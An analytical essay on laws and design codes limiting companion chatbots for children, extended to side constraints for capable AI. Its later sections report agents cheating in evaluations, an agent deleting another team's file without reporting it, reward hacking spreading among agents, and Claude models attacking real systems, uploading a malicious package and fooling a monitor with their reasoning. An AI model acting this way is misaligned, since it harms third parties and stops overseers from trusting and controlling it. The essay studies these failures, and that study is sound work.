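On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, a California law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. The law's main duties start on 1 July 2027.

SB 1119 has its own list of replies that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including simulated romantic interest, claims to have feelings, and "suggesting the child needs to return frequently". But it also sets limits that don't depend on what the chatbot says. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), four default settings apply to minors:

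- the chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones
- the app sends no push notifications
- a session lasts at most one hour
- a child gets at most two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots

Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings, so for many children they will work like bans.

The limit on memory corresponds to SB 976's limit on feeds. A chatbot that can't use last week's conversation can't write "you never told me how it went with your sister" to draw a child back in. Unlike SB 976, SB 1119 makes an exception for information needed for a child's safety, so a chatbot could remember not to discuss dieting with a girl recovering from an eating disorder.

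Time limits have a justification for chatbots that they lack for video. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a child in her third hour may be talking to a less safe product than she was in her first. But a child in distress might reach the limit mid-conversation. SB 1119 requires a referral to crisis services but makes no express exception to the time limit. A careful company would connect her to a helpline before ending the session.

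The drafters seem to have learned from the litigation over the design code. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child", so harm to one unusually sensitive user wouldn't put a company in breach. A company that doesn't want to check ages may give everyone the children's protections. Companies must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, which many families failed to do on social media. The maximum penalties are $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 for an intentional violation, twice those in the design code.

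Inspection is weaker. Companies must have an independent audit by 2029, but those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including the ones with the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes, but not the large general-purpose chatbots. The legislature also removed an earlier version's general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to minors.

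SB 1119 may also leave a gap in timing. It deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, and Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January, six months before the replacement duties begin. During those months, a company might not even have to remind a child to take a break.

### Measures elsewhere

The August 2026 New Mexico order against Meta also requires the company to prevent children from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots, as quoted by KSL NewsRadio. The order does not limit how absorbing Meta can make other chatbot conversations.

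In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. In June, the House passed its own online safety package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its exceptions, the draft could put the rules in California and Washington State at risk.

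In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of these bills copy social media measures that don't work, such as age verification and blanket bans. This is a strong objection to the GUARD Act. De Freitas's earlier research found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, and a ban would take that away from a fourteen-year-old who has just moved to a new town. SB 1119 lets him keep the chatbot but forbids it from encouraging him to depend on it for emotional support. Ambrose prefers parental controls, but few families turn them on unless the law makes them the default.

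European law relies more on outcomes. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age, if this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm, so pressuring a child to stay when they say goodbye would probably not be enough on its own. In Britain, the Online Safety Act left out some chatbots that talk to one user at a time. In February 2026 the government promised to bring them under the Act's duties on illegal content, but those duties wouldn't stop a chatbot from keeping children up with harmless conversation.

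China's 2025 draft required a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. It also barred companies from making inducing dependence a design goal. Few other instruments limit design goals so directly, though an inspector would need internal records to enforce this rule. The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) sets out a voluntary process for developers to work through the risks to children at each stage of building and running an AI system.

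In the following table, a ban on certain replies counts as a limit on features because it leaves the chatbot fewer options.

| Instrument | Status | Kinds of limit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Features, procedures |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Data, features, quantity, procedures |
| Washington HB 2225 | In effect from January 2027 | Features, procedures |
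| New Mexico order | August 2026; Meta plans to appeal | Features |
| GUARD Act | Cleared committee in April 2026 | Access to companions |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In application since February 2025 | Outcomes |
| China's draft measures | Published in December 2025 | Features, access, the objective |
| 5Rights code | Voluntary | Procedures |

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The courts' distinction between what software does and what it displays helps little here, because a chatbot does nearly everything by writing. A rule against flattery restricts replies based on their content, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny if the replies are protected speech.

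A mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a relationship with one of its characters. In May 2025, at an early stage of the lawsuit, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point. Judge Davila's reasoning about feeds could support the same result, since a chatbot that picks whichever reply keeps the user talking conveys no particular message from the company. That reasoning applies less well when a company has written down the values its chatbot should express, as several now have.

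SB 1119's limits on time, memory and notifications are less vulnerable to legal challenge because they apply regardless of what the chatbot writes. The law also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force.

### Rules that companies wrote themselves

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The models should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, point them towards family, friends and other offline support, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what the chatbot can and can't do. They should also refuse romantic role-play with a teenager even if the teenager presents it as fiction, which makes this rule much like a side constraint. The advice to encourage offline relationships limits engagement more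 directly, since following it well should sometimes end the conversation.

These rules apply only if the system identifies the user as a teenager. In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT, which uses signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the user is active. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version, and an adult can switch back by proving their age. OpenAI chose this default voluntarily, but SB 976 will require a similar one from 2027.

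Other companies limited access. Character.AI first capped open-ended chat for under-18s at two hours a day, then ended it in November 2025 and offered them interactive stories instead. Anthropic restricted its Claude app to adults. Google, by contrast, began letting parents give children under 13 access to its Gemini chatbot through supervised accounts in 2025.

Meta's case shows that a written rule can itself be the problem. According to KSL NewsRadio, Reuters reported in 2025 that company documents had allowed Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said the passages were mistakes and removed them, and in January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. An engineer who trained a chatbot to follow the original document would have produced the behaviour that the New Mexico court later prohibited.

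### Testing chatbots with children's accounts

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI shortly before it ended open-ended chat for minors. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults using children's accounts talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction. The groups chose the characters and judged the replies themselves, so the rate may not be typical, but it is too high to dismiss as a few bad samples.

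*DarkBench*, by Esben Kran and colleagues (2025), tests a wider range of chatbots. It sends 660 prompts to each model and counts manipulative replies, including attempts to form a friendship that keeps the user coming back. Meta's Llama 3 70B attempted to form such a friendship in 97 percent of the relevant tests. The models date from 2024 and earlier, and the prompts don't come from children, so the benchmark is more useful as a method than as a guide to current products.

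A chatbot can give a different answer each time, which makes a clean result harder to interpret than it would be for a default setting. If an app gives a manipulative goodbye once in every 1,000 conversations, the chance that 200 tests catch at least one is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

If a chatbot gives a manipulative reply to one goodbye in 1,000, an inspector would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. On an app where a million children say goodbye each day, that rate means 1,000 manipulative replies daily. Flourish gave none in 200 test conversations, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. Washington and California sensibly ask for "reasonable measures" instead of perfection, but neither says what rate is low enough. A regulator could publish an acceptable rate, and companies can cheaply run thousands of test conversations to check whether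 they meet it.

### A tutor that says "come back tomorrow"

Suppose a chatbot helps a ten-year-old with fractions for twenty minutes and then writes, "Come back tomorrow and we'll try the harder ones." A good teacher might say the same. Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues (2006) reviewed several hundred experiments and found that people generally remember more when they spread out their study than when they cram, so returning tomorrow may be what the child needs. But a company could also arrive at that sentence by testing which endings bring users back most often.

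The two state laws treat the tutor differently. Washington exempts "narrowly tailored educational tools", according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The exemption would let a tutor invite the child to return, but it would also let the tutor write "I'll be so sad if you miss tomorrow". A general-purpose chatbot that the same child uses for homework wouldn't obviously qualify for the exemption.

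SB 1119 has no similar exemption for chatbots that tutor schoolchildren. The bill would cover this tutor if it has enough personality to count as a companion, for example because it has a name and chats with the student about her day. Inviting her back tomorrow once probably doesn't suggest that she "needs to return frequently", but inviting her back every day might.

No list of phrases can settle this, because the teacher and the engagement optimizer can use identical words. What differs is when the tutor uses them and what the company measures. Suppose a company tries three versions, with these invented results:

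| | No invitation | Invitation when practice is due | Invitation every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a week | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Score on a test a month later | 60% | 72% | 72% |

When the tutor invites the child back because practice is due, she does one more session and her score rises by 12 points, so this counts as teaching. Inviting her every day adds three more sessions, but she learns nothing more. A company that keeps the daily invitation because sessions doubled is optimizing for engagement. The tutor should also stop inviting her to practise fractions once she has mastered them.

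Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, expresses the same idea in terms of character. It says the model should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. This is a good description of how the model should behave, but a regulator would still need evidence of the results. It could require the company to choose its invitations based on what children learn, and to keep records of the experiments that show it did.

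California's default on notifications is a useful fallback while nobody has those records. The tutor may invite the child back at the end of a lesson, but the app can't send her a notification during dinner the next evening unless a parent has allowed it.

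## What the codes show about side constraints for more capable AI

The company that builds a tutor can do something no legislature has managed with a video feed: train the system itself to follow a limit. Developers already do this for AI agents that write software and work for hours without supervision, where a breach could cost far more than a night's sleep. Whether the design codes hold a lesson for these developers depends on an argument by analogy:

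1. A platform and its recommender pursue a target, engagement, that departs from children's interests.
2. The codes limit that pursuit from outside and leave the target alone.
3. The codes' failures follow from this arrangement.
4. An AI system that pursues a target under written limits is in the same arrangement.
5. Developers should therefore expect the same failures, and copy the drafting that avoided them.

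The failures are of five kinds:

| Failure | Example | Wording that does better |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined value | California's "materially detrimental" | SB 976 defines a feed by the data it uses |
| Misjudged scope | Limits that cover only users known to be minors | From 2027, SB 976 covers everyone not reasonably determined to be an adult |
| Open substitute | A "next" button replaces infinite scroll | A required pause, whatever the child taps |
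| Empty compliance | TikTok's 60-minute prompt | A test of whether children's sessions get shorter |
| Poor checking | Recommenders that outsiders can't inspect | Auditors see the company's own experiments |

The right-hand column is less secure than the middle one. Courts have examined the feed definition, but the rule on unknown ages hasn't taken effect and the last three entries are only proposals.

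### When a partial target does harm

An imperfect target can still do good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which it eventually does harm. In their model a person cares about several things, such as a child's fun, sleep and schoolwork, and gives a machine a target that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- more of each thing is always better for the person
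- resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another
- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad
- at least one thing the target omits can fall low enough to do serious damage
- the machine keeps going until it has raised the target as far as possible

Under these assumptions, the person's well-being eventually falls below any given level, provided the omitted thing can decrease far enough. This is true no matter which things the target includes or what method the machine uses.

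In their worked example, the designer of a recommender cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total value is A + B + C + D, and limited attention means A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. The target includes only A and B, which are easier to measure. Suppose the recommender starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and neither can fall below zero.

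| A and B, each | C and D, each | Target (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the target also raises total value. The last step adds about 0.1 to the target but lowers total value by nearly 2. A company watching only the target would see steady progress throughout.

The theorem supports the claim that engagement departs from children's interests, but only as a warning about strong optimization. It doesn't predict when this happens, and it can't show that today's feeds have passed the point where more optimization leaves children worse off. Real companies also stop short of maximum optimization, because users who feel miserable enough leave. The evidence that some feeds have gone too far comes from measurements such as Meta's figures on late-night use.

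Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to require the machine to leave everything the target omits exactly as it was, so that any rise in the target is a real gain. This is very close to a side constraint, but it can block improvements. In the example, starting from the top row with C and D fixed at 7, the recommender can't raise A or B at all, so the designer never reaches the total of 20. It is also hard to tell a machine not to affect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

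The other remedy is to revise the target regularly to track what the person currently cares about most. The guarantee holds only if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Vermont's Attorney General has to review the state's rules every two years. A company running back-to-back two-week tests would complete about fifty in that time, so lawmakers are far too slow for this remedy. A developer that controls its model's training can revise much faster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem with other work on reducing such risks by limiting how strongly a system optimizes. Such a limit would keep the recommender near the second row.

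### Why legislators left the target alone

The second claim is accurate with few exceptions. China's draft rules for companion chatbots would stop companies from making dependence a design goal. California's legislature considered a similar clause for chatbots and dropped it. In New Mexico, the judge refused to change how Meta's algorithm ranks content, partly because the state couldn't say in measurable terms what it wanted.

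Legislators mostly regulate from outside because they can't see the scoring formula and would struggle to write a better one. AI developers, by contrast, choose what training rewards. This difference weakens the analogy even before we consider the failures, and it suggests that developers should first correct what training rewards, since the codes couldn't correct the scoring formula.

### Other explanations for the failures

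Free-speech law, lobbying and small fines could each explain why the codes have disappointed, and none of these factors has much to do with how optimizers behave. One way to test these explanations is to look for failures that occurred where the factors were absent.

The First Amendment explains why California lost its risk assessments and its default on like counts, but not why the ICO's campaign in Britain had changed no recommenders by May 2025. Lobbying may explain why strong clauses, such as the ICO's early advice against nudges that "extend their use", disappear from drafts. But a company can also comply with a code without serving its purpose, which is a different problem from weak wording.

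Small fines are an explanation that is harder to dismiss. Reddit's British fine was about five days of revenue, and no law required TikTok to introduce its 60-minute prompt. A large enough penalty might have produced a better prompt. But a regulator can't fine a company for a useless prompt unless the law distinguishes useless prompts from useful ones, so the drafting problem has to be solved first. Some failures also occur without anyone weighing a fine, as may have happened when Instagram's search suggestions led a test account around the company's own block.

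The arrangement therefore explains open substitutes and empty compliance well. It also explains misjudged scope, because a company that benefits when a user counts as an adult has a reason not to find out that she is twelve. It explains vague wording and poor checking less well. "Materially detrimental" failed in court under a doctrine that protects people from vague laws, and no such doctrine protects a model. Checking was poor partly because TikTok could appeal against a demand for documents, whereas a developer can read its own model's logs. Developers still have to define their terms and check those logs, but they have less excuse than legislators for failing to do so.

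### Prohibitions and judgment in published AI rules

The main objection to treating an AI system like a platform is that training can make a limit part of how the system decides. No one expects TikTok to accept the UK Code as its own values, but Anthropic hopes for something like that from its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies mostly on the model's judgment and compares Claude to an experienced senior professional whom people trust to make decisions without following a checklist.

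The constitution also contains a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping to create biological weapons, which Claude should not weigh against anything else. These restrict only Claude's own actions. Claude must never help make such a weapon, but it isn't required to use every available means to stop others from making one. This is Nozick's distinction between a side constraint and a goal of minimizing violations.

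The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who may change a rule. Root-level rules bind the model whatever a developer or user asks. Below them are defaults that developers or users can change, within limits set at higher levels. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Who may change a rule also matters in the design codes, since a default is much stronger if only a parent can change it.

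| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibitions | A short list of hard constraints | Root-level rules |
| Most other cases | Judgment, guided by explained reasons | Ranked instructions and adjustable defaults, with worked examples |
| If the text runs out | Follow the spirit of the document | Consider the intent behind the instructions |

When Anthropic introduced the constitution, it explained that fixed rules are more predictable, transparent and testable, but that models may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore uses them only for a few high-stakes behaviours. This reverses Kaplow's advice to write rules for common conduct and standards for rare conduct. The reversal makes sense because Kaplow was counting the cost of legal advice, whereas a model can consider a standard in every conversation with almost no extra computation.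 The remaining reasons for a fixed rule are the damage a mistake would do and the risk that somebody will argue the model out of its judgment.

Judgment works better with guidance, as family courts and negligence law show. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany finds many broad principles in Claude's constitution, but also definitions, a ranking of priorities and multiple examples. The examples serve partly as precedents, and the model has them before its first hard case. California's design code gave companies nothing comparable.

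In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it prioritizes safety and the hard constraints mainly in case its attempt to teach Claude good values falls short. Much like the codes, the written limits would then have to constrain a system whose aims differ from their purpose.

### Filling the gaps in a written limit

A parent who pays a babysitter to keep a child quiet until ten doesn't have to write "no sleeping pills" into the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the economics of contracts to explain why this works between people and might not with a machine. Human contracts are usually incomplete, meaning they don't specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. People fill the gaps from external structures, including law and custom. The sitter knows without being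 told what the parent, a neighbour or a judge would say about the pills. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can reason this way.

Platforms' experience suggests that understanding a limit's purpose isn't enough. Meta's well-being team knew what a break reminder was for, but the company's leaders put core metrics first. A model might likewise understand exactly what a limit is meant to achieve and still choose the action that scores higher. Where the limit leaves a gap, the model needs to understand the gap and have a reason to fill it as the limit's author would have wished.

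O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose human law as another source of limits. They argue that AI agents should be designed to obey it, since capable agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the proposal's central innovation as "legal actorship", under which an agent could bear legal duties without gaining the full rights of a legal person.

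Courts can take a company's money, and its managers can lose their jobs, but a model has no salary or savings to lose. Its obedience has to come mostly from its design, though courts can still hold the people who built it liable. An AI system may therefore be harder to deter than a platform.

Requiring an AI to obey the law would help most with clear offences, such as breaking into a computer. It would help less with engagement, because most tactics for increasing engagement are legal. A law-following agent working for a video company could comply fully by replacing infinite scroll with a "next" button. If the agent had to follow California's design code, it would still have to guess what loss of sleep counts as "material".

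### How models behave under written limits

Researchers can now test directly whether models keep to written limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute counts as cheating any shortcut that is outside a task's scope or explicitly banned by the rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In its cyber tests, over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1 percent of the time. CyberScoop reports that when a user challenged the models, fewer than half of their answers described the rule-breaking as wrong.

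Newer models can do much better. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent.

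One of the scenarios closely resembles empty compliance. An agent was instructed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The deletion freed up space as instructed, but the other team lost its work.

The range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent suggests that these failures aren't inevitable for a system that pursues a target. All of these agents had tasks to finish, and some almost never cheated. Developers' choices evidently matter a lot. But Gray Swan's scenarios and AISI's cyber tests measure different things, so the lower rates in December don't by themselves show how much models improved during the year.

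How often agents cheat also depends on how they expect their work to be checked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

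Rejection without any further penalty is a poor deterrent for companies too. Regulators want to publicize a violation so that other companies learn from it. But because rejected behavior can spread from one agent to another, a developer running many agents may do better to remove the rejected work from their shared record, a step the codes never had to cover.

### Misjudging whether the surroundings are real

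*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, contains the clearest example of misjudged scope. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. None of the instructions stated which systems were in scope.

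In July Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed their surroundings were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real, and had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

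Mythos 5 could continue its task as long as it concluded that nobody would get hurt. A platform under an actual-knowledge trigger is in a very similar position, because it gains viewing time by not knowing a child's age. In both cases, the limit depends on a fact, and the party that has to establish that fact benefits from a particular answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a simpler mistake about scope. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system and the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better instructions would probably have helped considerably.

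SB 976's rule of treating users of unknown age as minors suggests how to write those instructions. A developer could tell an agent to treat every system as real and off limits unless the instructions name it. The agent would sometimes stop needlessly in a simulation, much as some adults will get an unpersonalized feed under SB 976. Somebody could then add the missing system to the instructions in a few minutes. But wording alone wouldn't have been enough for Mythos 5, which kept explaining away the evidence it saw.

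By the end of Mythos 5's training, Anthropic also found milder biased reasoning in about 2 percent of episodes. Most commonly, in 42 percent of the flagged cases, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. Another 13 percent involved finding a loophole, and both kinds resemble the reasoning of TikTok's managers.

Some of the remedies worked. Anthropic trained one version of the model on more tasks designed to teach boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. That version averaged 2.8 for bias on a scale from 1 (least) to 10 (most), while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that training can make models better at keeping to limits, and it counts against treating them just like platforms.

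The reason Mythos 5 missed some of that training is less reassuring. Anthropic trained one version with early boundary-teaching tasks and one without them. It released the version without them because its employees found that version much more usable and its safety tests showed only a small difference. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake. A system that follows its limits can be annoying, so a company that competes for users has a reason to prefer one that is a little less careful. Instagram's leaders faced a similar choice over the break reminder. AI, too, has two optimizers, the model and the company that tunes it, and improving the model doesn't remove the pressure on the company.

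Checks on an AI model, like inspections of a company, can also fail when they rely on the explanations of the party being checked. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's reasoning as evidence that the surroundings were simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Other monitors that Anthropic tested did catch the behaviour.

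### What greater capability changes

A more capable model is better at inferring the intent behind a limit. It can recognize that a ban on infinite scroll is also meant to cover a button with the same effect, and it can apply a standard to a case that no list mentions.

The same ability helps a model find the button. In the recommender example, a more capable optimizer gets further down the table, where each small gain in the target brings the largest losses elsewhere. Anthropic also raises the possibility that future models might recognise a test and behave better during it, which Volkswagen's cars could do only with special software.

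Evidence on the balance is limited but fairly encouraging. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat in AISI's tests was unrelated to its capability, and that researchers blamed training methods instead. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. The test software was also designed to provoke harmful behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

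A falling rate of violations may not be enough. In simplified form:

expected harm = number of tasks × share with a violation × harm per violation

If the share of tasks with a violation falls from 8 percent to 0.8 percent while the harm each violation can do grows a hundredfold, expected harm per task still rises tenfold. Total expected harm rises further as agents take on more tasks. Developers therefore need limits that get stricter as the possible damage grows, and a fixed prohibition makes most sense for actions that could cause irreparable harm.

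The behavior that training rewards seems to matter more than a model's capability. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another company, that variant attacked in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. A developer that adds written limits but leaves a bad training target in place recreates the legislators' problem, even though the developer, unlike the legislators, chooses the target.

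### Writing "do not foster compulsive use" for a tutor

The analogy therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it first suggested. If training leaves a system with a reason to get around a limit, developers should expect some limits to cover too much or too little, some to leave other routes to the same result, and some to be followed in form but not in purpose. The lessons about drafting limits are useful to the extent that training is imperfect, and they apply to the developer itself even if the model behaves perfectly.

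A company that tells its AI tutor "do not foster compulsive use" has reason to be cautious about relying on the model's judgment to apply that instruction. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and found that they did worst at supporting learning and skills. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9 percent of evaluations in this area and avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3 percent. Another model did the scoring, and human experts agreed with it in 83 percent of the cases they reviewed.

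The instruction can also take the form of each of the five kinds of limit:

| Kind | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Data | To invite a student back, use only what she has practised, when, and how well she did |
| Feature | When a student says goodbye, reply once, without a question or an offer |
| Quantity | Stop after 45 minutes a day, once the student has finished the current problem |
| Outcome | No more than 1 in 100 students may use the tutor after 11 p.m. on three or more school nights a week |
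| Procedure | Adopt a new kind of invitation only if students score higher on a test a month later; record every trial |

The data limit is worded precisely and applies to every student, so nobody has to establish an age. An auditor can list the data the system receives. But the company can still use averages across all students to choose the practice schedule that brings the most of them back. If that schedule marks fractions as "due" every day, the child gets a daily invitation to return, even though the system uses only permitted data.

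The limit on goodbyes has a small problem of scope, since a child may write "mum's calling" instead of "bye", but a model with reasonable judgment can handle that. The larger problem is that a tutor could use another tactic to keep the child from leaving. It could mention in the nineteenth minute that the next problem contains a trick, and the child would never get as far as saying goodbye. Inspectors can run thousands of test conversations cheaply, but they would miss this tactic because they would be checking the farewell.

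A cap of 45 minutes a day leaves little to interpret, and the tutor can't extend a session past it by being more enticing. But the cap applies whatever the reason for the session. It cuts off a student who is beginning to understand long division the night before a test, and it doesn't stop one who gets up at midnight to use the tutor for ten minutes. Students can also get around it by using a second app with its own 45 minutes.

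The outcome limit defines only one harm, lost sleep. It deals with substitutes best, because every trick that keeps students up late adds to the total, even if nobody anticipated it. Checking compliance requires correct time zones and usage logs that no one has falsified. The limit isn't a side constraint in Nozick's sense, because with a million students it allows 10,000 to stay up late three nights a week. A company just below the limit has no reason to help them.

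The procedure applies to the company's own search. In the earlier example, the company could adopt the invitation sent when practice is due but would have to reject the daily one, which brought more sessions but no more learning. It could still comply in name only by choosing an easy test, or by running twenty trials and reporting only the one that happened to show a gain. The wording therefore requires a record of every trial, which helps only if somebody outside the company reads it.

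| Kind | Undefined value | Misjudged scope | Open substitute | Empty compliance | Poor checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Avoided | Avoided | Remains | Remains | Mostly avoided |
| Feature | Avoided | Small risk | Remains | Remains | Partly avoided |
| Quantity | Avoided | Remains | Remains | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided |
| Outcome | Avoided for sleep | Small risk | Mostly avoided | Partly avoided | Depends on the logs |
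| Procedure | Avoided if the test is fixed | Small risk | Partly avoided | Remains | Depends on an auditor |

The outcome limit and the procedure are the best pair, because the outcome limit covers tricks that nobody foresaw and the procedure stops the company from adopting them for the wrong reason. The data limit is easy to add. A cap on minutes seems the least suitable for a tutor, since a child can still learn a great deal after reaching it.

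The model can't follow either half of that pair, because in one conversation it can't see how many students were up late last week or what a trial showed about test scores. It can keep its farewell short and stop when the time is up. The company has to follow the rest, so even a perfect instruction for the model wouldn't cover the optimizer that decides which version of the model children get.

The instructions should also include the original words. Suppose a student writes, "I did these until two last night and I couldn't stop." None of the model's specific limits applies, because she hasn't said goodbye, it is four in the afternoon, and she has used 20 of her 45 minutes. But a tutor that understands "do not foster compulsive use" would tell her that the fractions can wait and that she should sleep tonight.
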